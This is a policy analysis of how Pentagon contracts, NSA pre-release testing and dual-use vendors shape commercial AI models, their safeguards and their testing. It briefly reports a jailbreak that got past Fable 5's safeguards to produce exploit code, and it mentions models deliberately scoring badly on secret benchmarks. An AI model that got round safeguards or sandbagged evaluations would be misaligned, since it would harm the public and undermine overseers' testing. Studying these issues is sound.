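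OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that monitors requests and can block them. It says it can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses its limits, and it will not supply models without safeguards. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work with the government. These details come from OpenAI's own description, and the company did not publish the contract terms behind them.

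| Term | Who has to act | Does it add to existing policy? | What if Pentagon policy changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | The Pentagon | No new limit, but perhaps a contractual claim for OpenAI | The limit may change too, because the wording refers to policy without a date |
| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | No new test, but perhaps a contractual claim | The 2023 text may still apply, because the contract gives its date |
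| No intentional domestic surveillance, added in March | The Pentagon | Probably, because it also covers personal data bought commercially | Unclear, because it begins "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Safety software and cloud-only deployment | OpenAI | Yes | No direct effect, but the Pentagon might object to a safeguard that blocks a lawful use |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | OpenAI | Yes | No direct effect |

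The Pentagon was due to revise the directive by September. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today" and that later changes won't loosen it. The wording supports this best for testing, because it cites the directive of 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control gives no date, so a new directive that required human control less often might weaken that limit while leaving the older testing language in place. Tillipman points out that outsiders can't judge how the contract treats later changes without seeing the full text.

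OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon agreement on 2 March, after a public backlash. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally", since the Pentagon could describe information about Americans as a by-product of another task. The published amendment does not address testing.

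Tillipman also asks what happens if the safety stack blocks something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. OpenAI's published text does not cover this case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the safeguard depends partly on how much the Pentagon wants the model.

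### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Much less is known about the other developers' terms. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but neither Google nor xAI appears to have published its contract language. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agreements made after the January strategy probably contain "any lawful use" or similar language.

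Some public statements hint at individual suppliers' terms. Hegseth's January announcement about xAI's Grok covered classified networks as well as GenAI.mil. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." But Altman was describing a rival, so his remark is not evidence of what xAI signed. A supplier can also permit every lawful use of its model and still test it thoroughly.

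### NSPM-11 and the power to change a system

In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House directed all national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

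Requiring a company to get approval before it updates its software could help testers. Suppose the Army has tested version 4 of a vehicle classifier and the company wants to install version 5. The Army can test the new version first, so soldiers aren't surprised by changes in how the software labels trucks. But corrections may also have to wait. If the company discovers that version 4 mistakes ambulances for military trucks, it can warn the Army but can't install the repair until someone approves it.

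Anthropic's arrangement already met much of this requirement. According to the undisputed evidence in California, Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed version of Claude and could only supply a new one for the Pentagon to evaluate. OpenAI's design looks harder to reconcile with the memorandum because OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it. An update that blocked a new type of request might count as preventing use or as a material modification. OpenAI and the Pentagon may have agreed on a process for approving updates, but they have not published one.

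The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

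Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as a rule against companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the main purpose, but the text doesn't mention usage policies, and a limit that exists only in writing may not give a company the "capability to prevent use". The policies in question also include reliability and rigorous testing, so an agency could invoke the same rule against a supplier that repeatedly obstructed tests, although nothing suggests that any agency has done so.

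In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials differ on how much the memorandum changes. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, sees a shift from voluntary tests at a civilian standards body to testing inside the national security agencies, with assurance as a contract term. Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity with the previous administration's policy. Nguyen adds that the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful. It prohibits unlawful surveillance, but Small Wars Journal notes that this prohibition, unlike the assurance and acquisition provisions, has no dedicated oversight or reporting mechanism.

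### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Two parties negotiate the terms privately, without public deliberation, and can change them the same way. When OpenAI's surveillance language proved unpopular, the company and the Pentagon rewrote it within days, and Altman announced the result on social media.

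Enforcement is also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. An other transaction agreement has only the dispute procedures that the parties wrote into it. If the military reaches the model through another contractor's platform, as it did with Claude through Palantir, the limits may be in a separate commercial agreement. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but the prohibited use would already have happened by then. Tillipman also cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the Iran campaign.

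Contracts have advantages over laws and voluntary toolkits. Congress can take years to pass a law, whereas OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement in a few days, though Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed". A contract can also be specific to one product and, unlike a voluntary toolkit, gives each side a legal claim against the other.

The reply works better for testing standards than for limits on use. The Army can check whether a product meets a testing standard before it pays. If the contract requires a classifier to find 90 of 100 trucks and it finds only 80, the Army can reject it. Maven's officials used contracts similarly when they added performance measures. A limit on use is far harder for a supplier to enforce, because any breach by the Army would happen later, possibly on a classified network that the supplier can't see. Tillipman's criticism is therefore strongest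 for the limits on use that Anthropic and OpenAI argued about, and weaker for testing requirements, which weren't the main issue in either dispute.

Another weakness, according to Rozenshtein, is that the government can buy from a competitor if one developer holds firm on its terms, so only legislation would survive a change of supplier. In *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon’s AI innovation pipeline*, Plummer suggests that Congress use acquisition rules to require every AI developer to meet baseline safety standards and document its model's intended uses before the military puts the model into operation. Plummer works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for such rules. The proposal would keep the terms enforceable, as they are in a contract, while making them public and the same for every developer.

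Congress may find it harder to learn what the current contracts contain. Crowell & Moring reports that on 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch and to withhold communications that the government considers privileged.

### Effects on public products

There is no public evidence that any developer changed its public usage policy or its civilian safeguards because of these contracts. The Pentagon had little reason to ask for such changes, since the "any lawful use" clause covers only the government's own use. A developer can comply with the clause by writing a separate policy for the military, as Anthropic had already done before the dispute.

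An earlier case shows how a developer can accommodate one agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court record contains no mention of a change for other customers.

The General Services Administration's draft clause would make it harder to keep government and commercial products separate, because many more agencies buy AI on commercial terms. Developers could loosen the safeguards on their ordinary products, but they would risk harm and bad publicity among a much larger group of customers. Maintaining another government version would often be cheaper, unless the developer had to retrain the model.

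The clearest influence in this episode was the public's influence on the military. Tillipman describes a consumer boycott of OpenAI that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, and an open letter supporting Anthropic from hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google. Within days, OpenAI had negotiated stricter terms on surveillance with the Pentagon.

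## Security agencies' tests of commercial models before release

A security agency can influence a model without buying it, by testing it before release and telling the developer what it found. In June 2026 President Trump gave a central role in such testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications.

### Misuse and reliability

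In a security test before release, evaluators check whether a model could help an attacker, for example by finding a flaw in a bank's software and writing code to exploit it. In military test and evaluation, testers mostly check whether a system works reliably for the people who use it. They also attack the system to see whether an enemy could break or deceive it.

A model that does well in an operational test can do badly in a security test, and vice versa. A coding model that rarely makes mistakes would do well in an operational test, but its accuracy would also make it more useful to a criminal. A chatbot that refused every question about hacking would do well in a security test but might still cite Army regulations that don't exist.

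### The order of 2 June 2026

Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the later change of course partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in existing computer code.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head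 of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as the period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the developer submitted it.

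The order lets the developer decide what to do with the test result. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", and the order does not set a pass mark for release or require the developer to fix problems. Nor may its provisions be read as authorizing a mandatory licence. A company that learns its model is good at breaking into computers can add safeguards, limit which customers get access, delay the release, or release the model anyway.

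Keeping the benchmark secret has the same advantage as withholding test images from a supplier, and it also stops developers from training a model to score badly on purpose. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold makes sense. PBS quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who supported a voluntary process but called the NSA director's wide discretion a "dangerous precedent".

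Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum requiring standard methods for testing whether AI works in national security use. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the two as competing instructions, because developers may have to hold a model back for review while agencies try to get it as fast as possible. Early access could in principle help with both review and fast adoption. Army testers who had a chatbot a month before its release could finish much of a realistic trial by the time the Pentagon wanted to deploy it. However, the order limits its benchmark to cyber capabilities and gives operational testers no part in the review.

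### A framework without a public text

The White House finished the framework on time but kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

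Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nolan's account is the closest thing to a public list of members, but it doesn't show which companies have since submitted a model. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

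People who attended the briefings described parts of the text to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, and only those with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework defines neither term clearly. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review, so the NSA may decide which models are covered without running all the tests. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

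Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because evaluators see almost the same product that customers will get. But Allenhöfer's argument for influencing a product early also applies here. When a model is nearly finished, the easiest response to a bad result is to add a filter or limit access, which may not be enough to fix the worst faults.

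Leaving out open models, which anyone can download and alter, creates a large gap. Nolan notes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: developers may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Ward & Berry expects that developers who decline will face awkward questions from customers and contracting officials if something later goes wrong, so "voluntary" may understate the pressure to join.

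### Releases that changed

At least two public releases changed in June 2026 after the government intervened. To help show what developers do without such pressure, the table also includes a model that Google shared with the government and a delay that Anthropic announced in November.

| Model | Who intervened | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Anthropic withdrew it for 19 days and added a new safety classifier |
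| GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices, by request | About 20 approved companies got it first; the public waited until 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Nobody, on the public record, though the government had early access | No reported change |
| Anthropic's latest frontier model, November | Anthropic itself | A six-week delay to strengthen protections against hacking |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, is the fullest account of the Fable 5 case. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality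 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

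So the public product changed, and an operational tester might think it got worse. If a software team sends 2,000 debugging requests a week to Fable 5, and the share it wrongly blocks rises from 1% to 3%, another 40 requests a week go to a weaker model. A security evaluator would count the blocked attacks as a success, but it would take a test with ordinary programmers to find out how much the extra refusals hinder their work.

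The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If they did think well of the old safeguards, the threat of continued export controls probably explains the new classifier better than any test result does. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a goal too vague to serve as a test standard.

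Without the directive, Anthropic might eventually have blocked the technique anyway, since it updates its classifiers regularly, but it is very unlikely to have withdrawn its best model for 19 days. The new classifier still doesn't count as a practice carried over from defense, because the government applied export control powers directly to a civilian product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic says it also worked with "relevant national security agencies" during this period, but it doesn't describe what they tested.

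After the episode, Anthropic promised designated government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also proposed an industry scale for ranking jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. MIL-STD-882 similarly combines the severity of a hazard with its probability. But engineers in many civilian fields also rank risks this way, and Anthropic's partners in the project are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, not a military standards office.

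Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that the limit was temporary, Reuters reported, and made the model generally available 13 days later. The government's request delayed the general release, but neither side has described a change to the model itself.

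A delay alone is weak evidence of government influence. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay more than three times as long as GPT-5.6's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it as the company's own decision and said it might last longer if protections weren't good enough by January.

### A civilian body tested first

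CAISI had been testing commercial models well before Trump gave the NSA its role. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing. In June 2026 Anthropic referred to nearly two years of work with the government on testing before deployment.

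CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That figure comes from the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which credits a report in Forbes. It gives an idea of how routine the work had become, but not of how often developers changed a product as a result.

A government evaluator who sees a product before release and doesn't work for its developer is much like a military operational tester. But frontier developers first accepted such evaluators from a civilian agency, under voluntary agreements and without a defense contract requiring it. The June 2026 order moved part of this civilian practice towards the Pentagon. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, told Fortune that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

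### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads, helped build a safeguard that Anthropic uses on ordinary customer traffic. Anthropic described the project in August 2025. NNSA specialists had been testing Claude since 2024. They gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, which avoided sharing customers' conversations with the government.

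Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it had already deployed the classifier in its misuse detection system. Like Maven's published scores, this figure doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, and the balance between them matters greatly when almost every user is innocent. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000. A test with 300 harmless prompts would have about a 74% chance of showing no false alarms, but the classifier would flag about 1,000 of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

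Of the cases here, this one depends most clearly on a security agency. Anthropic had its own reasons to block questions about nuclear weapons and could have written a filter from public sources. But it could not have reproduced the NNSA's judgment of which details are dangerous, because much of the underlying knowledge is secret. The classifier would probably not exist in its present form without the agency.

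The NNSA didn't require it, though, by contract or otherwise, and Anthropic adopted no military test procedure. The agency contributed expertise about a hazard. Claude's answers to customers about reactor physics are no more accurate than before.

### The request about cryptography

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The New York Times attributed the request to the NSA. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

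In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027. They were also strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not announce a pause.

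The last of those measures affects the public product. The statement doesn't link it to the NSA's request, and the companies had another obvious reason to adopt it, since a customer who used Claude or ChatGPT to break a bank's encryption would do them enormous damage. They had also discovered the danger through their own tests. The timing alone can't show whether they would have adopted the measure without the NSA's request.

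A pause would have meant less testing of models' ability to break codes, and developers can't know how dangerous a model is at this unless they let it try. The NSA had a serious reason to want secrecy. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that the agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" in its own public notice, while a joint notice it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA's work also includes breaking codes, so it has an interest in who else learns about such weaknesses. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

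### What the NSA does out of sight

The NSA may have more influence than these cases show. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and he likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

If that is right, part of the Pentagon helps decide which AI models the public can use and when, which is far more influence over civilian products than any purchasing rule has had. But the brief report doesn't name the models or give the evidence against them, and its count may include Fable 5, although the public record points to the Commerce Department in that case. VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team leading models, which is hard to accept given CAISI's work on Fable 5.

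The dangers VandeHei describes are still misuse and theft. Security testing has led to classifiers on public products, restricted launches and perhaps cancelled launches, but it has not brought military T&E to those products. The NSA could clear a chatbot for release after finding that it doesn't help hackers, without checking whether it gives a nurse the right dose.

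## What dual-use companies do in their civilian products

Defense requirements should be easiest to trace at companies that sell testing, because they can offer civilian customers a method they developed for the Army. Scale AI, Applied Intuition and Robust Intelligence have all sold AI testing tools to both defense and civilian customers. Frontier developers sell models instead, and several offer separate government versions.

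Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements and testimony, which are more reliable on dates and customers than on product quality. Dates matter most here because a company can't have copied a practice from a military requirement that was introduced after the practice began.

### Scale AI and withheld test data

Scale AI, founded in 2016, labels training data for self-driving car programs at companies such as GM and Toyota. It has worked with the Defense Department since 2019, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, described that work as bringing commercial AI into the department (Wang (2023), in *Written Statement*).

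In August 2023 Scale AI launched a commercial service for testing language models, which it described in its *Test and Evaluation Vision*. The same month, more than 2,000 people attacked eight leading models on Scale's platform at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to congressional testimony in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) by Michael Kratsios, then Scale's managing director.

Six months later, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, hired Scale for a year to create a framework for testing language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating large* (2024) describes the plan in enough detail to compare it with the civilian service.

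| Practice | Civilian service, August 2023 | Pentagon contract, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | A fixed set of prompts for each new version | Automated tests that give a first picture of each new model |
| Expert judgment | Specialists look for strengths and weaknesses | Military staff help write model answers, which go through several reviews |
| Written result | A report card | A model card |
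| Monitoring in use | Software checks live answers and sends odd ones to a person | Models alert officials when they stray outside the subjects of the tests |
| Test data withheld from developers | Not mentioned | "Holdout datasets" |

The civilian service came first in four of the five rows. Scale AI said in a press release about the contract that it would build the military benchmarks into its existing test platform. The Pentagon was mainly adding subject matter, such as how to organise the findings of an after-action report. It had to add this because, as CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out, most AI benchmarks were designed for commercial, academic or consumer purposes.

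The last row looks more like a spillover. Later in 2024, Scale AI began publishing rankings of commercial models, using private datasets that it said "can't be gamed". It therefore used a withheld test set in a civilian product soon after a defense contract called for one.

But Scale also had a strong civilian reason to withhold its test data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions it has never seen, and 300 of the 1,000 questions in a public test have leaked into its training data. If it answers all 300 leaked questions and 70% of the other 700 correctly, it scores 79% and looks better than a competitor that scores 75% without having seen any of the questions. One of Scale's first private tests, GSM1k, consisted of newly written school mathematics problems similar to those in a popular public test, so it could expose models that had memorised the public one.

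Withholding test data was also ordinary practice in machine learning long before 2024. In the late 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded competing speech recognition projects on the condition that they be scored on recordings the researchers hadn't seen. This history makes it even less likely that Scale first learned of the idea from its defense contract.

The military may have influenced the name of Scale's service more than its methods. Civilian developers usually talk about "evaluation", but Scale sold its service as "Test & Evaluation" after working with the Pentagon for four years. In its 2023 description of the service, Scale takes its examples of good practice from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It mentions the Pentagon as a customer with special needs, such as preventing leaks of classified information.

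Kratsios knew military testing well from his time as the Pentagon's acting research chief, but when he told Congress that testing was standard "in nearly every industry", he gave medical diagnostics as his example. He was arguing for civilian rules, so a civilian example was more useful. Wang told senators in December 2023 that testing was standard for nearly all Pentagon platforms but "does not yet exist for AI". He had a reason to exaggerate the gap, because he also asked for $100 million for AI testing, some of which Scale might have won. But if he was even roughly right, the Pentagon had little AI testing practice for Scale to copy when it launched its service in August 2023.

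Scale's civilian evaluation work has kept growing. Its researchers have published tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security, and the company became the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI (Scale AI, *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*). It introduced 15 new benchmarks in 2025 (Liu, *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, 2025). It offered its rankings to government customers so that they could "also" measure models with them (Scale AI, *Scale Public Sector*, 2025), another move from civilian to military use.

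Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) dates the company's evaluation work with model developers and other customers to 2023 and its work with CAISI to 2025. It doesn't mention the 2024 Pentagon contract, although a successful military framework would have been a useful example in an essay urging the government to commission outside evaluators, a service Scale sells.

Simcoe and Toffel's study of green buildings suggested another way for defense to help, by paying for the first independent testing laboratories. Scale is close to being such a laboratory, but model developers were already paying it for tests before the Pentagon hired it to design any. Defense money could still help it expand. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon raised the ceiling of an agreement with Scale from $100 million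 to $500 million in May 2026. Any part of the department can use the agreement to order any Scale product without a new competition (Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*). Those products include data labeling and planning software, so the ceiling doesn't show how much will go to testing. Harris, who leads Scale's defense business, also makes the marketing claim that the platform helps keep military AI "reliable, auditable, and trusted", but offers no test results.

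### Applied Intuition and the car industry

Applied Intuition sells software for developing self-driving vehicles and testing them in simulation. Its co-founder Peter Ludwig told Congress that the company began with cars in 2017 and first dealt directly with the Pentagon in 2021 (Ludwig, in *Statement of Mr. Peter Ludwig*). The company won three small research contracts in 2022 and 2023, which Ludwig said gave it "the necessary signal to adapt our commercial tech" for the military. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program has since used Applied Intuition's simulation tools to evaluate driving software.

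The company had already adopted civilian safety standards. In November 2021 the German certifier TÜV Nord approved Applied's simulator under ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems (James (2021), in *Applied achieves ISO 26262 certification for Simian and launches Applied Test Suites*). The approval covers developing systems at the standard's strictest safety level. Applied also launched ready-made tests that recreate scenes specified by the American road safety regulator, a United Nations body and Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program.

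Carmakers also write safety cases. Applied Intuition's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* advises them to draw on UN rules, Euro NCAP and standards from ISO and UL (an American safety organisation), all of which are civilian.

Simulation appeals to both markets because road testing alone would take too long to show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, so any careful developer would use it whether or not the Army did. *Test & Evaluation for Autonomous Military Vehicles* (2022), an Applied Intuition article for military buyers, cites a study by the research organisation RAND. With human drivers, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. RAND estimated that a self-driving car would need more than 11 billion miles of testing to demonstrate that it was 20% safer than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers about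 22 million miles a year, so the test would take about 500 years.

The tests differ more than the tools. A civilian car must stay in its lane, obey traffic signals and avoid pedestrians. An Army vehicle may have to cross open ground at speed with a poor radio link, and choose a route from which it can detect an enemy without exposing itself. A company can use one simulator for both, but it needs a separate scenario library for each.

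The Army also requires a safety assessment by its own engineers, which a simulator can't supply. In the second part of the article, Applied Intuition explains that the manufacturer of a major new vehicle first tests the prototype and reports its hazards and the controls that reduce them. Army engineers then make their own assessment before soldiers may use the vehicle in operational tests. American carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. If Applied's civilian customers began inviting an outside body to repeat their safety assessments before each launch, they might be adopting a military practice. Applied instead suggests that the Army add commercial simulation methods to its own trials.

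Pentagon officials have been receptive to commercial practice. Senior staff from the Pentagon's research and engineering office visited Applied Intuition to learn about it (*Applied hosts delegation from the Undersecretary of Defense for Research & Engineering*). Maynard Holliday, one of the office's senior officials, said the Pentagon "must continue to harness commercial best practices". The company published the remark on its own blog, but it is still a Pentagon official's statement that the military was learning from industry. The office also sets policy for developmental testing, so civilian methods reached people who write the military's rules.

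In May 2026 CDAO chose Applied Intuition to build the platform for Autonomy Factory, a program that will give the whole department shared tools for developing, testing and certifying autonomous systems (Applied Intuition (2026)). If the program succeeds, much of the military's testing of autonomous vehicles and aircraft will use software from a company that developed its expertise working with carmakers. This need not lower standards, because military programs may get far more test scenarios than they could write themselves, and the law still doesn't accept simulation alone as operational testing for major programs.

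Applied Intuition's *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (2025) describes making an Army infantry vehicle fully autonomous in ten days. The claim is good advertising and shows that the technology is easy to transfer, but ten days is too short for the testing the Army normally requires before soldiers depend on a vehicle.

Military work could still improve some of Applied's civilian products. The company also serves mining, farming and construction, which use off-road vehicles, and scenarios written for the Army might help a mining truck handle mud or a lost signal. Ludwig emphasized the company's Pentagon work in a statement but mentioned no such case.

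### Robust Intelligence

Robust Intelligence made software that attacks an AI model to find its weaknesses and filters dangerous inputs once the model is in use. In March 2022 the company announced a Pentagon contract "for up to $950,000,000" (Robust Intelligence, 2022). The figure is marketing, because the contract only gave the company the right to compete for orders with many others. It was one of 23 vendors that joined in that round alone (GovConWire's *23 vendors added to $950M Air Force Joint All Domain C2 Support*). The U.S. Air Force said each vendor in an earlier round of what appears to be the same contract could receive between $1,000 and $950 million. The award therefore doesn't show that the Air Force ordered any tests from the company or set a standard for them.

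The company already had civilian customers. The 2022 announcement lists PayPal, Expedia and the medical device maker Medtronic, and the company had published a case study on Japanese online payments the previous November. By May 2024 it counted the Pentagon, JPMorgan Chase and IBM among its users (Robust Intelligence (2024)).

The customers in Robust Intelligence's *Trusted by leading companies* give commercial reasons for testing. Expedia, which runs hundreds of models for tasks such as pricing, wanted its teams to test the same way before and after release, and reportedly saved the work of more than two data scientists a year. The insurer Sompo Japan commissioned a risk assessment early in the development of a chatbot. The tests found weaknesses the developers hadn't expected, and the insurer is using the results to help write AI guidelines for the whole group.

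These are advertisements, so they may overstate the savings. But the company presumably chose the arguments most likely to persuade other buyers, and military standards weren't among them. If Air Force requirements had made its product better for banks, a company that advertised a $950 million ceiling would have had good reason to say so.

Robust Intelligence said its work on standards involved the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software security group OWASP, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the Pentagon and other agencies. The MITRE project is the most closely connected to defense, but it produced a shared database of AI risks that nobody has to use to win a contract.

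Cisco bought the company in October 2024 and used its technology as a foundation for its AI Defense product (Cisco). Such a purchase could bring a small supplier's military experience to thousands of civilian customers. To trace this influence, a researcher would need the Pentagon's orders and a test in Cisco's product that matches one of them and didn't exist before that order.

### Government versions of frontier models

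Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in June 2025. Only people who work in classified environments can use them (Anthropic, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*). A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models can run at the top secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). They understand intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better, and they refuse less often when given classified material.

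Anthropic says Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. If so, the company applied its commercial tests to a military product. But the right answer to the same test can differ between the two versions. Suppose a tester asks a model to summarise a document marked secret. The public version might be right to refuse, because the user may be holding a leaked document. A cleared analyst needs the summary, so the same refusal would be a fault in Claude Gov. The refusal rates in a public system card therefore may not describe the government version.

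The permitted uses differ too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to the public, allows the company to adjust its restrictions for certain government customers. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, while bans on disinformation campaigns and weapons design remained. Anthropic further loosened its terms for the Pentagon before their dispute in 2026. These exceptions did not change what ordinary customers could do.

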